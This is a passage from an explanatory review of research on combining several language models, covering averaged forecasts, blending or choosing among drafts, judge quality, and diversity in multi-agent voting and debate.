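The figure of 0.63 is probably too high, because some of the reference answers are wrong. One of them gives a person 2 × 10⁹⁰ ancestors, so every sensible answer appears far too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič set aside 144 questions on which the models' median estimate was more than three orders of magnitude from the reference. On the other 385, the correlation was 0.41, and bias still accounted for 82% of the squared error. But this screen also removes any question on which the reference was right and the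 models shared a large error, so 0.41 may be too low. Even on the screened questions, all ten models erred in the same direction 19% of the time. If each model were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, this would happen only 0.2% of the time.

The mixed team's advantage is also less certain than the errors of 1.45 and 1.80 suggest. On another measure, the share of estimates within one order of magnitude of the reference, the team scored 38.4% and its best member about 34%. In a separate run that used the median instead of the geometric mean, the same five models scored only 33.1%. The confidence intervals of the team's two results overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. All the estimation results come from one set of problems, and none of the models has more than 20 billion parameters. Stronger models may have smaller or more similar biases.

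### Averaging forecasts from different models

Researchers have tested averaging with much stronger models in forecasting, where each model gives the probability that an event will happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity applies, so an average of forecasts always scores at least as well as its members do on average. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, found that even averaging repeated forecasts from the same system improved accuracy considerably, and that the median of ten forecasts did about as well as their mean.

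Beating the best member is harder with probability forecasts than with estimates of a quantity. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, so errors on the same question never have opposite signs, and the average can't beat the best forecast on that question. Over several questions, the average can beat the best member if different members do best on different questions. Suppose two events both happen, and one model gives them probabilities of 90% and 50% while another gives them 50% and 90%. Each model has a Brier score of (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. Their average gives both events 70% and has a lower, better score of 0.09.

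In *ForecastGym* (2026), averaging four models' forecasts brought no such gain. The mean forecast scored 0.219 and the median 0.215, while the best single model scored 0.217 (lower is better). A user who did not know which model was best could therefore have averaged them with almost no loss of accuracy. The price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcomes, scored 0.176, and blending the models' forecasts into that price made it slightly less accurate.

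Douven asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for forecasts without a web search. The main comparison used 94 questions that were settled only after every model's training data ended, so no model could have learned the outcomes. The plain average of the forecasts scored 0.313, worse than always forecasting 50%. A weighted combination fitted on 160 earlier questions scored 0.241 and beat every individual model. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, meaning that a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

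Douven argues that the weighting works by exploiting differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's weight was related to how weakly its errors correlated with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48) and hardly at all to its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, though, the first correlation falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Much of the improvement may also come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious, since always forecasting 50% would have achieved seven eighths of it. But caution doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the weighted combination was also better at telling which events would happen. Given one event that happened and one that did not, it assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 63% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance.

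The most favourable evidence for mixing models comes from *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), by Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic. They asked which five forecasts a developer should average, drawing on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model trained specifically for forecasting. On 113 questions from a forecasting tournament, the best combination was two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

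Grok ranked third individually but was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Mixing just those two improved on the better one by at most 0.6 points. All five candidates had similar individual accuracy, which gives averaging its best chance of beating the best member.

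Aitchison and colleagues had only three forecasts per model, so their search could not consider five forecasts from the same model and was partly bound to favour a mixture. They also chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, which makes the gains look larger than they would be on new questions. They regard the ranking of the models' contributions as more reliable than the exact figures, but without confidence intervals it is hard to tell how much of Grok's 1.7-point contribution is due to chance.

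## Blending or choosing among drafts by different models

When an ensemble's members write essays, plans or summaries, the ensemble usually either has a judge choose one draft or blends them. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether the drafts should come from different models or from repeated runs of the best one.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a layered design in which several models each draft an answer to the same request. The models in the next layer read the request and all the drafts, and each writes an improved version. After one or more such rounds, a single model writes the final answer. Its prompt includes a warning that some drafts may be wrong and an instruction not to simply copy them.

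Wang and colleagues used six open models and had one of them, Qwen1.5-110B, write the final blend. They tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 user requests. A grader based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one by GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length. The three-layer system scored 65.1%, GPT-4o scored 57.5%, and WizardLM, the best of the six models, scored 51.3%.

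To test whether using different models mattered, they also ran a simpler version with six drafts and one round of blending. It scored 61.3% when six models wrote the drafts and 56.7% when one model wrote them all.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated this comparison but used WizardLM for all six single-model drafts. Their design, called Self-MoA, blends drafts that differ only through random sampling. It scored 65.7%, while the mixed team scored 59.1%.

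The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because both found that drafts from WizardLM alone made a better blend than drafts from six different models. In Wang and colleagues' table, six WizardLM drafts lead to a score of 63.8%, compared with 61.3% for the mixed team. But Wang and colleagues compared the mixed team with repeated drafts from a weaker model. That model was almost certainly Qwen1.5-110B, because the 56.7% they report for one repeated drafter is also the table's figure for Qwen in that role.

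### Quality against difference

Li and colleagues explain their result as a trade-off in which adding other models makes the drafts more varied but usually lowers their average quality. They examined this with three small models, each the best of the three on a different test: general knowledge (MMLU), predicting what short programs do (CRUX) and competition mathematics (MATH). On every test, six drafts from the best model for that test beat all 13 mixtures they tried.

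On two of the tests, the mixtures scored below the specialist answering once by itself. The best mixture scored 47.0% on CRUX, where the coding model alone scored 49.5%, and 67.6% on MATH, where the mathematics model alone scored 69.6%. The uniform team also scored below the mathematics model on MATH, at 68.4%, when a general model weaker at mathematics wrote the blend. Blending clearly helped only on MMLU, where it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.0% for the uniform team and 68.9% for the best mixture.

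Li and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature as well, which gave them about 70 teams per test, and fitted the equation

blend's accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + γ.

Quality is the drafters' average accuracy, and diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct responses a set contains. Both are measured in standard deviations, so their coefficients are comparable.

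| Test | Effect of quality, α | Effect of diversity, β |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| CRUX | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| MATH | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |

Both effects are positive, so among teams of equal quality, those with more varied drafts tended to produce better blends. But a smaller drop in quality is enough to cancel the benefit of more diversity. The ratio β/α gives the size of that drop for each standard deviation of added diversity, which is 0.72 standard deviations on MMLU and 0.31 on CRUX.

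By this reasoning, mixing should help most when the models are about equally good, as it did in Josef Chen's votes on checkable questions. Li and colleagues' evidence for this is mixed. After blending 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B, they added drafts from a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2% when that model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is equally accurate on MMLU, and fell by more than 1.5% when it was a model about 5% less accurate. But when they compared blends of six drafts, an even split between Qwen and Llama scored 70.7%, while six drafts from Llama scored 71.3% and six from Qwen scored 69.0%. Qwen wrote the blend each time, so the blend of six Llama drafts also combined two models.

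### A threshold for the selector

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the value of a mixed team depends on the combining rule. Let M be the average quality of a team's drafts and O the expected quality of the best draft on each task. They define the quality of a selector, s, as the share of the gap between the two that it captures:

s = (quality of the chosen draft − M) / (O − M).

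A selector that picks at random has s = 0 and one that always finds the best draft has s = 1. The team's expected result is M + s(O − M). If a uniform team always delivers the best model's average quality, μ, the mixed team does better only when s is above

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

Suppose the best model averages 0.8, the mixed team's drafts average 0.7, and the best of them averages 0.9. The threshold is then (0.8 − 0.7)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5. With the mixed team, a judge with s = 0.3 would get 0.76, which is worse than the best model alone, and a judge with s = 0.7 would get 0.84, which is better. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that a blend has an s of about zero or below, because it dilutes the best draft with the others.

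They tested the idea on 42 tasks, from debugging code to writing a poetry cycle. Three judges, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model, chose among the drafts by comparing them in pairs. The same judges then compared each team's result with a single answer by Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than one call to Opus. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, which had not helped choose the drafts, later repeated the final comparison as a check.

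| Drafters | Combining rule | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges choose | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges choose | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Drafters vote for a draft | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet writes a blend | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges choose | 0.93 | 0.73 |

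The original figures are inflated because the same judges chose the drafts and then graded them. Under the independent judges, the differences between the mixed team with a judge and the three alternatives in the next rows shrank by 53% to 67% but kept their direction. A third independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated 99.6% of its comparisons as ties, so the researchers left it out of their main estimate.

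The original judges also disagreed about the mixed team. Before a correction for each judge's bias, the team's win rate was 0.96 with Sonnet as judge, 0.76 with GPT-5-mini and 0.60 with the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model, the only original judge unrelated to any drafter, gave the three copies of Opus 0.62, so its scores showed no advantage from mixing. Judges' preference for similar models may have helped GPT-5.4's drafts when GPT-5-mini was the judge, but it can't explain the 0.96 from Sonnet, which belongs to the same family as the Opus baseline.

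A larger problem is the choice of baseline. If the judges simply preferred GPT-5.4's answers to those of Opus, a designer could have beaten Opus by always using GPT-5.4. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ Phase A+/B*, recommend checking for this by comparing any judge with a rule that always picks the same model. Maryanskyy and colleagues leave the comparison with the strongest member to future work. They also tested only one team made up of copies of one model, so three copies of GPT-5.4 or Gemini might have beaten Opus too.

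The team in which Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, replaced GPT-5.4 had the highest win rate. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak draft makes the best one easier to recognise. But they had not planned this comparison, and the swap changed the mix of model families as well as the level of skill, so the result is weak evidence that adding less capable models helps.

### What copies offer a judge

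The threshold formula assumes that a judge gains nothing by choosing among drafts from the same model. Maryanskyy and colleagues see support for this in the independent check, where all 756 verdicts on the Opus team were ties. But they acknowledge that the judges may have missed real differences. Even across all the teams, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared ties in 77% of comparisons and GLM-5 in 50%.

Other experiments found large differences between drafts by the same model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two open models chose among responses by a single model, and a separate model graded the choice. The chosen response scored 7.8 points higher than a single response when there were 4 to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes a competition entry in which Llama 3.1 8B proposed critical questions about an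 argument and a judge picked the useful ones. A perfect selector would have raised the share of useful questions by 34.2 points over random picking, but the judge raised it by 3.4. The judge therefore captured about a tenth of the gain available from copies (s ≈ 0.1).

If copies differ in quality, a good judge improves the uniform team as well. Let O_u be the expected quality of the best draft from the uniform team. The mixed team wins when M + s(O − M) exceeds μ + s(O_u − μ), which gives a new threshold:

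s* = (μ − M) / [(O − M) − (O_u − μ)].

If the best of several drafts by the best model averages 0.85 in the example, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.1/0.15 = 0.67. If that draft averages 0.9, the threshold reaches 1, and even a perfect judge gets no more from the mixed team than from the copies. The formula only applies if mixing widens the gap between the average and the best draft more than repeated sampling does; otherwise the mixed team cannot beat the copies. It also assumes that the judge is equally good with both teams, although drafts by different models may be easier to tell apart.

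### How well judges recognise the best draft

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured s directly and called it "recovery". GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Choosing the highest-scoring response captured 21.0% of the possible gain over a random choice.

The judge's scores had looked better than that because their correlation with the reference scores was 0.47. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, some of which lead to worse responses from every model. Choosing a draft means comparing responses to the same prompt, and among those the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also gave both responses the same score in about 67% of pairs, and a tie for the top score leaves the choice to chance. All four responses came from Llama models, so they may have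 been harder to tell apart than drafts from different companies' models.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly worked much better, raising s from 0.21 to 0.61 on 7,000 pairs. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad response, which makes the choice easier, and Landesberg reports that the improvement did not always hold in stricter tests with four candidates. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents were likewise less accurate at finding one correct run among several flawed ones than at scoring a single pair.

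In the worked example, a judge with s = 0.21 would get a quality of 0.74 from the mixed team, less than the 0.8 that the best model delivers without a judge. A judge with s = 0.61 would get 0.82, which beats the uniform team if its drafts are all equally good. But a modest difference in quality between the copies is enough to reverse this result. If the best of the copies averages 0.85, the same judge gets 0.83 from the uniform team.

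### What a blend adds and loses

The assumption that a blend is no better than an average draft is also doubtful. In a simple counterexample from Galat and Rizoiu, the correct answer to a question is the list A and C, but one model answers A and B, and another answers B and C. A judge that picks either list gets only one correct item, while a combined list contains both, along with the wrong item B. In their entry to a biomedical question-answering competition, merging lists from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 found more of the correct items than any single model did. GPT-5.5 alone still scored best on a measure that also penalises wrong items.

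Blending can also correct mistakes that every draft contains. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model blended several of its own attempts at the same question. On about 1% of questions, the blend was right even though every attempt was wrong, so choosing one of the attempts could not have given the right answer. The blend disagreed with the majority vote on 5% to 7% of questions and was right in 82% to 86% of those cases.

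A blend can lose good material too. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) tracked grading criteria that exactly one draft satisfied. Answers blended directly from the drafts still met 43.7% of these criteria, compared with 51.1% when another model first organised the drafts' claims, agreements and conflicts. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) combines both approaches for visual puzzles by letting its judges pick a candidate solution or assemble a new one from partly correct candidates. However, the system can't check an assembled solution by running code.

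Maryanskyy and colleagues write that neither side of the earlier dispute had varied the combining rule, but Wang and colleagues had. They tested Qwen1.5-110B both at choosing one of the six drafts and at writing a blend, and the blend scored considerably higher. Maryanskyy and colleagues found the opposite with Sonnet.

The blending model's skill could explain much of the difference. With the same six drafters, Wang and colleagues' system scored 61.3% when Qwen1.5-110B wrote the blend, 52.9% when WizardLM did, and 41.5% when dbrx did. WizardLM was the best of the six models on its own but third best at blending. In the 2026 experiment, Sonnet rewrote drafts by three stronger models, and the judges compared the result with an answer by Opus. The win rate of 0.18 may partly reflect the difference between Sonnet and Opus as writers. None of the five conditions had Sonnet blend three Opus drafts,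 so the experiment can't separate that difference from the effect of blending. It also can't test Li and colleagues' finding, which concerns blends of drafts by a single model.

### Choosing drafters that suit the blender

The models that write the best answers do not always write the best drafts for a blend. Llama-3-70B alone scored 34.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and Qwen1.5-110B alone scored 43.9%. But when Wang and colleagues had Qwen write the blend, it scored 60.6% using Llama's drafts and 56.7% using its own. This may be because Llama's drafts contained more that Qwen would not have written itself.

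Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, select drafters by how well they work with one another and with the blending model. Their artificial example shows why judging the drafters alone can fail. The blender has a private clue about a yes-or-no question. Two drafters look useless because each is right only half the time and they rarely disagree, but the clue is correct exactly when they agree. The blender can therefore follow its clue when they agree and reverse it when they disagree, which always gives the right answer. No other pair of drafters raises its accuracy above 90%. Selecting drafters for accuracy, disagreement or mutual information with the correct answer would miss this pair.

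Zhang and colleagues' most reliable method builds a team one drafter at a time. At each step, it tries every available model alongside the drafters already chosen, has the blender answer 400 questions with known answers, and keeps the model that gives the highest accuracy. It then picks the best prompt for that model. They applied this method to eight models with five prompts each, or 40 possible drafters, on three sets of multiple-choice questions: competition mathematics (AIME), causal reasoning (CLadder) and MMLU-Pro.

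| Drafts given to the blender | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |
| Five from the most accurate model | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Five chosen for disagreement, above a minimum accuracy | 48.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Five whose drafters GPT-5.2 rated highest | 44.8% | 76.0% | 56.5% |
| Five chosen by trials with the blender | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |

Blending five drafts from the most accurate model worked badly on AIME. Zhang and colleagues found that such drafts tend to be all right or all wrong, so on many questions the blender receives no correct answer. When drafts are chosen for disagreement, often about half are right, which may not be enough to lead the blender to the correct answer. GPT-5.2's ratings were also a poor guide, but it rated each drafter's average quality, so this does not show how well it would pick the best draft on a given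 question.

Choosing drafters through trials with the blender was among the two best methods in five of six settings, three of which left out the strongest model. It beat giving the blender all 40 drafts by at most 2.4 points in any setting, and it did slightly worse on AIME with the full pool. Its main benefit is that the blender reads only five drafts, although selection took about 16,000 calls to the blender. The models were mostly older ones, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning. Their main comparison is between ways of choosing drafters, so it does not establish how much a blend gains over the best model alone.

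### An experiment that could reconcile the results

Settling the dispute would require an experiment that compares a mixed team with teams made up of copies of each member. Every team would write the same number of drafts, and the experiment would combine each set both by choosing one draft and by blending them. The same strong model should do the choosing and the blending, so that a difference in skill between two models does not distort the comparison, and separate graders should score the results. If the experiment reported the average and best draft scores for every team, researchers could calculate s and test the threshold. A further control would give the blender one draft repeated several times, to measure how much it improves an answer just by rewriting it.

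If Maryanskyy and colleagues are right, the mixed team's advantage should grow with the quality of the judge and disappear when the judge model blends the drafts instead of choosing one. If the blender's skill explains their result, replacing Sonnet with Opus should remove much of the gap between blending and choosing. If copies of the best member gain as much from a good judge as the mixed team does, a designer who knows which model is best has no reason to mix models.

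## Two mixed agents against sixteen identical ones

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents with different models and personas can match or beat sixteen identical agents. A persona is a role set in the prompt, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The paper supports this result with a theory of how much a team can find out about an answer, and with experiments in which teams vote or debate. If the result holds in general, a designer should vary agents before adding more of them.

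### What a team can find out

Suppose someone has read a four-option question and considers all four options equally likely. Their uncertainty is 2 bits. The team's outputs can remove all of that uncertainty but no more, whether the team has two agents or two hundred. With X for the question, Y for the correct answer and Z₁ to Zₙ for the outputs, Yang and colleagues write this limit as

I(Z₁, …, Zₙ; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X).

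H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the part of it that the outputs remove. Each new output increases I only by the information that earlier outputs lacked, so an agent whose output always matches an earlier agent's does not increase I.

The limit is the same for uniform and mixed teams, so Yang and colleagues compare them by imagining a task in which the answer follows from many separate pieces of evidence. A team has K "effective channels", or independent lines of reasoning, and each has a probability α of revealing any given piece. The expected share of uncertainty left is then at most (1 − α)^K. With α = 0.5, this bound is 50% after one channel, 25% after two and 12.5% after three, so the first few channels bring most of the benefit. Copies of an agent mostly reason along the same lines and add few new channels, while a different agent may add one.

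In this model an extra channel never hurts, because it reveals either true evidence or nothing. Real agents also give wrong answers, and a vote counts those. The model describes what an ideal reader could learn from all the outputs, but a vote keeps only the most popular answer. We can use the model to explain why adding copies soon stops helping, but only experiments can show whether adding a different agent improves a vote.

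### The teams behind the comparison

The experiments used seven tests covering grade-school mathematics, science, formal logic, medicine, common misconceptions and two kinds of commonsense reasoning. The agents ran on three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16. The table gives average results for voting.

| Team | Smallest team that matches 16 identical agents | Best accuracy at any size |
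|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models, different personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%, and the mixed pair with personas scored 67.7%. But the 65.3% is an average over three teams, one for each model, so the pair may not have beaten the best of them. The pair could also include only two of the three models, and Yang and colleagues do not say which two. If it left out the weakest model, it had an advantage unrelated to diversity.

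Variety can hardly explain a good result from a vote of two in any case. When two agents disagree, something has to break the tie. If a coin toss does, the pair's accuracy is

P(both right) + ½ P(exactly one right),

which is exactly the average of the two members' accuracies, however much or little their errors overlap. If the tie always goes to the same member, the pair is as accurate as that member. Only a tie-break that uses more information, such as the agents' confidence, can make the pair better than both. On the grade-school mathematics test, a mixed pair without personas scored 86.5%, while the single agent listed beside it scored 50.8%. Unless the tie-break was unusually good, the pair must have contained a much stronger agent than that one.

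Yang and colleagues tabulate each model's results separately only for the formal logic test, which has 126 questions, judging by the percentages. The next table shows voting accuracy on that test. "Best single model" means the highest-scoring of the three uniform teams at each team size.

| Agents | Best single model, no personas | Mixed models, no personas | Best single model, personas | Mixed models, personas |
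|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 43.7% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| 12 | 44.4% | 48.4% | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 44.4% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 54.0% |

Without personas, mixed teams of four or more beat the best uniform team by 4 to 6 points. With personas, the difference ranged from −1.6 to +4.0 points, or at most five questions. Two identical Llama agents, at 45.2%, also did slightly better than sixteen identical agents on any of the three models. Sixteen identical agents were easy to beat on this test because most of them added nothing.

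Yang and colleagues found that mixing models beat the best single model by up to 14.3 points, but that figure comes from debates among eight agents with personas. Debating hurt the Qwen and Llama teams, although it mostly helped the weaker Mistral teams. Eight Llama agents with personas scored 52.4% by voting but only 35.7% after a debate. Eight mixed agents scored 53.2% after a debate, about the same as a plain vote among copies of Llama. When two agents with personas debated, the mixed pair scored 38.9%, less than the Mistral pair (39.7%) and less than sixteen Mistral agents without personas (44.4%).

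The most convincing of these results is the gain of a few points from mixing models of similar accuracy. This gain is slightly larger than the 2.7 points Josef Chen measured in his matched teams.

### Whether a persona changes the errors

Yang and colleagues estimate the number of channels from the text of the outputs, with a measure called K*. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and K* estimates how many different directions those lists point in. K* ranges from 1, when all outputs are alike, to the number of outputs. These are the results for voting on the science test, ARC.

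| Team | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models, different personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas alone made the outputs more varied than mixing models did, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. They seem to have changed how the agents wrote much more than which questions the team got wrong. Nogueira and colleagues similarly found that a new prompt barely changed which tests programs failed.

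On formal logic, personas raised the score of two Qwen agents from 38.1% to 45.2%. When two agents vote and a coin toss breaks ties, the pair is only as accurate as its average member, so the personas probably made the individual agents better. The most extreme case is GPT-5-mini, where a pair scored 0% by voting without personas and 35.7% with them. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the grading program could not read the model's answers and that the new prompts fixed the problem. Yang and colleagues instead conclude that models with weaker baselines benefit more from variety. To tell whether the gain came from better prompts or from varied ones, they would need a team in which every agent has the same well-chosen persona, which none of their four kinds of team provides.

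Across all the tests, K* correlated with accuracy at 0.39. The correlation rose to 0.54 when Yang and colleagues calculated K* from the correct outputs alone, and they infer that variety among correct lines of reasoning drives performance. But this second version of K* is 1 by definition when a team has only one correct output, and it can be high only when a team has many. It therefore tends to rise with accuracy whether or not variety helps.

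Jozefiak (2026), in *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, tested personas directly in a small personal trial with rules fixed in advance. Ten agents, all running on Claude Opus 5, forecast whether new posts on Hacker News, Reddit and X would become popular within 48 hours. Five were clones with identical instructions. The other five had different "lenses": a specialist for each site, a historian of trends, and an agent with no knowledge of recent events. On the first night, the lenses gave very different reasons for their forecasts, but their five probabilities lay within 0.05 of one another on 26 of the 30 posts. The forecasts correlated at 0.909 among the lenses and 0.959 among the clones.

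After 14 nights and 4,130 scored forecasts, the agents with lenses had the better Brier score, 0.0225 against 0.0275, and had won nine nights. If the two groups were equally good, the agents with lenses would still win nine or more nights about 21% of the time. Jozefiak reports that giving every post the same probability would have done as well as either group, which he blames on a base rate he got wrong by a factor of fifteen. The trial therefore cannot show whether lenses help agents that have some skill at the task.

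### Debate, voting and a second attempt

Early debate experiments made mixing models look promising. In 2023, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* tested a debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard on twenty grade-school math problems. Together the two models solved 17, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard alone solved 11.

A debate normally ends in a vote, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested the two separately and found that voting alone accounted for most of the gain usually attributed to debate. To explain this, they offer a mathematical model in which a round of discussion does not, on average, change an agent's belief in the right answer, because shifts towards it and away from it cancel out. Yang and colleagues' task-by-task results are consistent with this. Voting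 was more accurate than debate by 1.3 to 4.9 points for mixed teams of every size, with and without personas. But in their summary averages the two methods are about equally accurate, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Revising an answer can help even when the other agents' answers contribute little. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna had agents answer a question and then revise twice under one of three conditions. Agents saw one another's answers in debate, only their own previous answer in self-correction, and answers to unrelated questions in a placebo condition. On difficult arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5-7B started at about 10% accuracy. Self-correction raised that by 18.2 points and debate by 16.4. On all three tests, a statistical check showed that debate and self-correction differed by less than 5 points. Among copies of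 one model, most of the benefit came from trying again, which fits the same researchers' later finding that one peer helped as much as 29.

### How debate reduces effective team size

Debate did make the answers more alike. To describe this, Bertalanič and Fortuna extend the formula for effective team size by letting the correlation change as the team grows. They set ρ = cN^(−β), which gives

effective size = N / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)].

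If β is zero, agreement does not change with team size, and the effective size never exceeds 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c. On the word problems, self-correcting agents had c = 0.34 and β = 0.25, so thirty of them had an effective size of about six. Debating agents had c = 0.57 and β close to zero, so thirty of them had an effective size of 1.8. Curves fitted to teams of two, three and five predicted the results for larger teams with an average error of 5.5%, so a designer can estimate the ceiling from a small pilot.

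Here ρ measures how often agents give the same answer, right or wrong. A team whose members were always right would have an effective size of one, so a low effective size is not necessarily bad. Five debating copies of Qwen3-8B, which alone was right on 87% of one test, counted as 1.02 agents. A high effective size is not necessarily good either. When Bertalanič and Fortuna scored the word-problem answers only as right or wrong, the effective size had a ceiling in the self-correction condition too. Much of the extra variety in that condition was among wrong answers.

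In a simple model of this convergence, an agent outside the majority adopts the majority's answer with a fixed probability for each majority member it sees. If that probability is 10%, each round of seeing k peers multiplies the remaining disagreement by about 0.9^k, and τ rounds multiply it by 0.9^(kτ). Seeing four peers for three rounds therefore leaves about 28% of the original disagreement, as does seeing two peers for six rounds. In the experiments, combinations with the same product of peers and rounds mostly ended within about 0.04 of one another on the agreement scale, although single-round debates fit the model less well. Showing each agent fewer peers therefore slows convergence, but with enough extra rounds the agents converge about as much.

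Mixing models was the only change tested that raised the ceiling during debate. With Qwen, Llama and Ministral in equal numbers, c fell from 0.57 to 0.35 on the word problems, which raised the ceiling from about 1.8 agents to 2.9. On two multiple-choice tests, the ceiling rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. β stayed near zero, so a mixed team of any size would still count as fewer than three agents, although the paper's abstract describes the result as an escape from the ceiling.

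### Following the majority

Agents follow a majority even when they have no reason to think it is right. De Marzo, Castellano and García measured this tendency in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), later published in *Science Advances*. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw everyone's current choices and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

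If m is the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing B, the probability that an agent chooses A is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The β in this formula measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent, and is a different quantity from the exponent above. Near a tie, the formula turns a lead of m into an average lead of about βm, so small leads grow into consensus if β is above 1 and fade if it is below. With β = 3 and a split of 60 to 40, an agent chooses the majority option 77% of the time.

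The attraction weakened as groups grew. According to ScienceAlert, Llama 3 70B could reach consensus in groups of up to about 30 agents and GPT-4o in groups of up to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did so with 1,000, the largest number tested. More capable models generally reached consensus in larger groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributes the limit to agents' trouble noticing a slight majority in a long list of choices. When the majority was 75 to 25, an agent followed it every time, whatever the group size. Making a group larger therefore doesn't protect it against a clear majority that is wrong.

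Since neither option was correct, these agents lost nothing by conforming. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu et al., 2026) studied teams in which some members knew more than others. The teams did worse than their best member, even when told who the expert was. The agents tended to discuss their way to a compromise between the expert's view and the others', when they should have given the expert more weight.

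Discussion between different models has modestly improved forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of three agents made forecasts on 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their own. Groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro improved slightly when all three had the same information. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve.

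### Variety in ideas

When the task is to produce ideas, varied output is valuable in itself. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss research topics and end each discussion with one proposal. They ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for each arrangement they tested. They measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, the same estimate of the number of distinct responses that Li and colleagues applied to drafts. In 87% of comparisons between two sets, the set with the higher score was also the one human experts judged more varied.

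Personas made a large difference to how varied the proposals were. Groups of early-career researchers scored 8.08 for variety, while interdisciplinary groups of experts scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were somewhat better, scoring 8.50 out of 10 for quality compared with 7.88. Seniority alone did not reduce variety, since senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones when all agents talked as equals. Chen and colleagues attribute the experts' lower variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. The arrangements ranked in the same order when the groups mixed models. Personas evidently change what an agent proposes much more easily than which questions it gets wrong.

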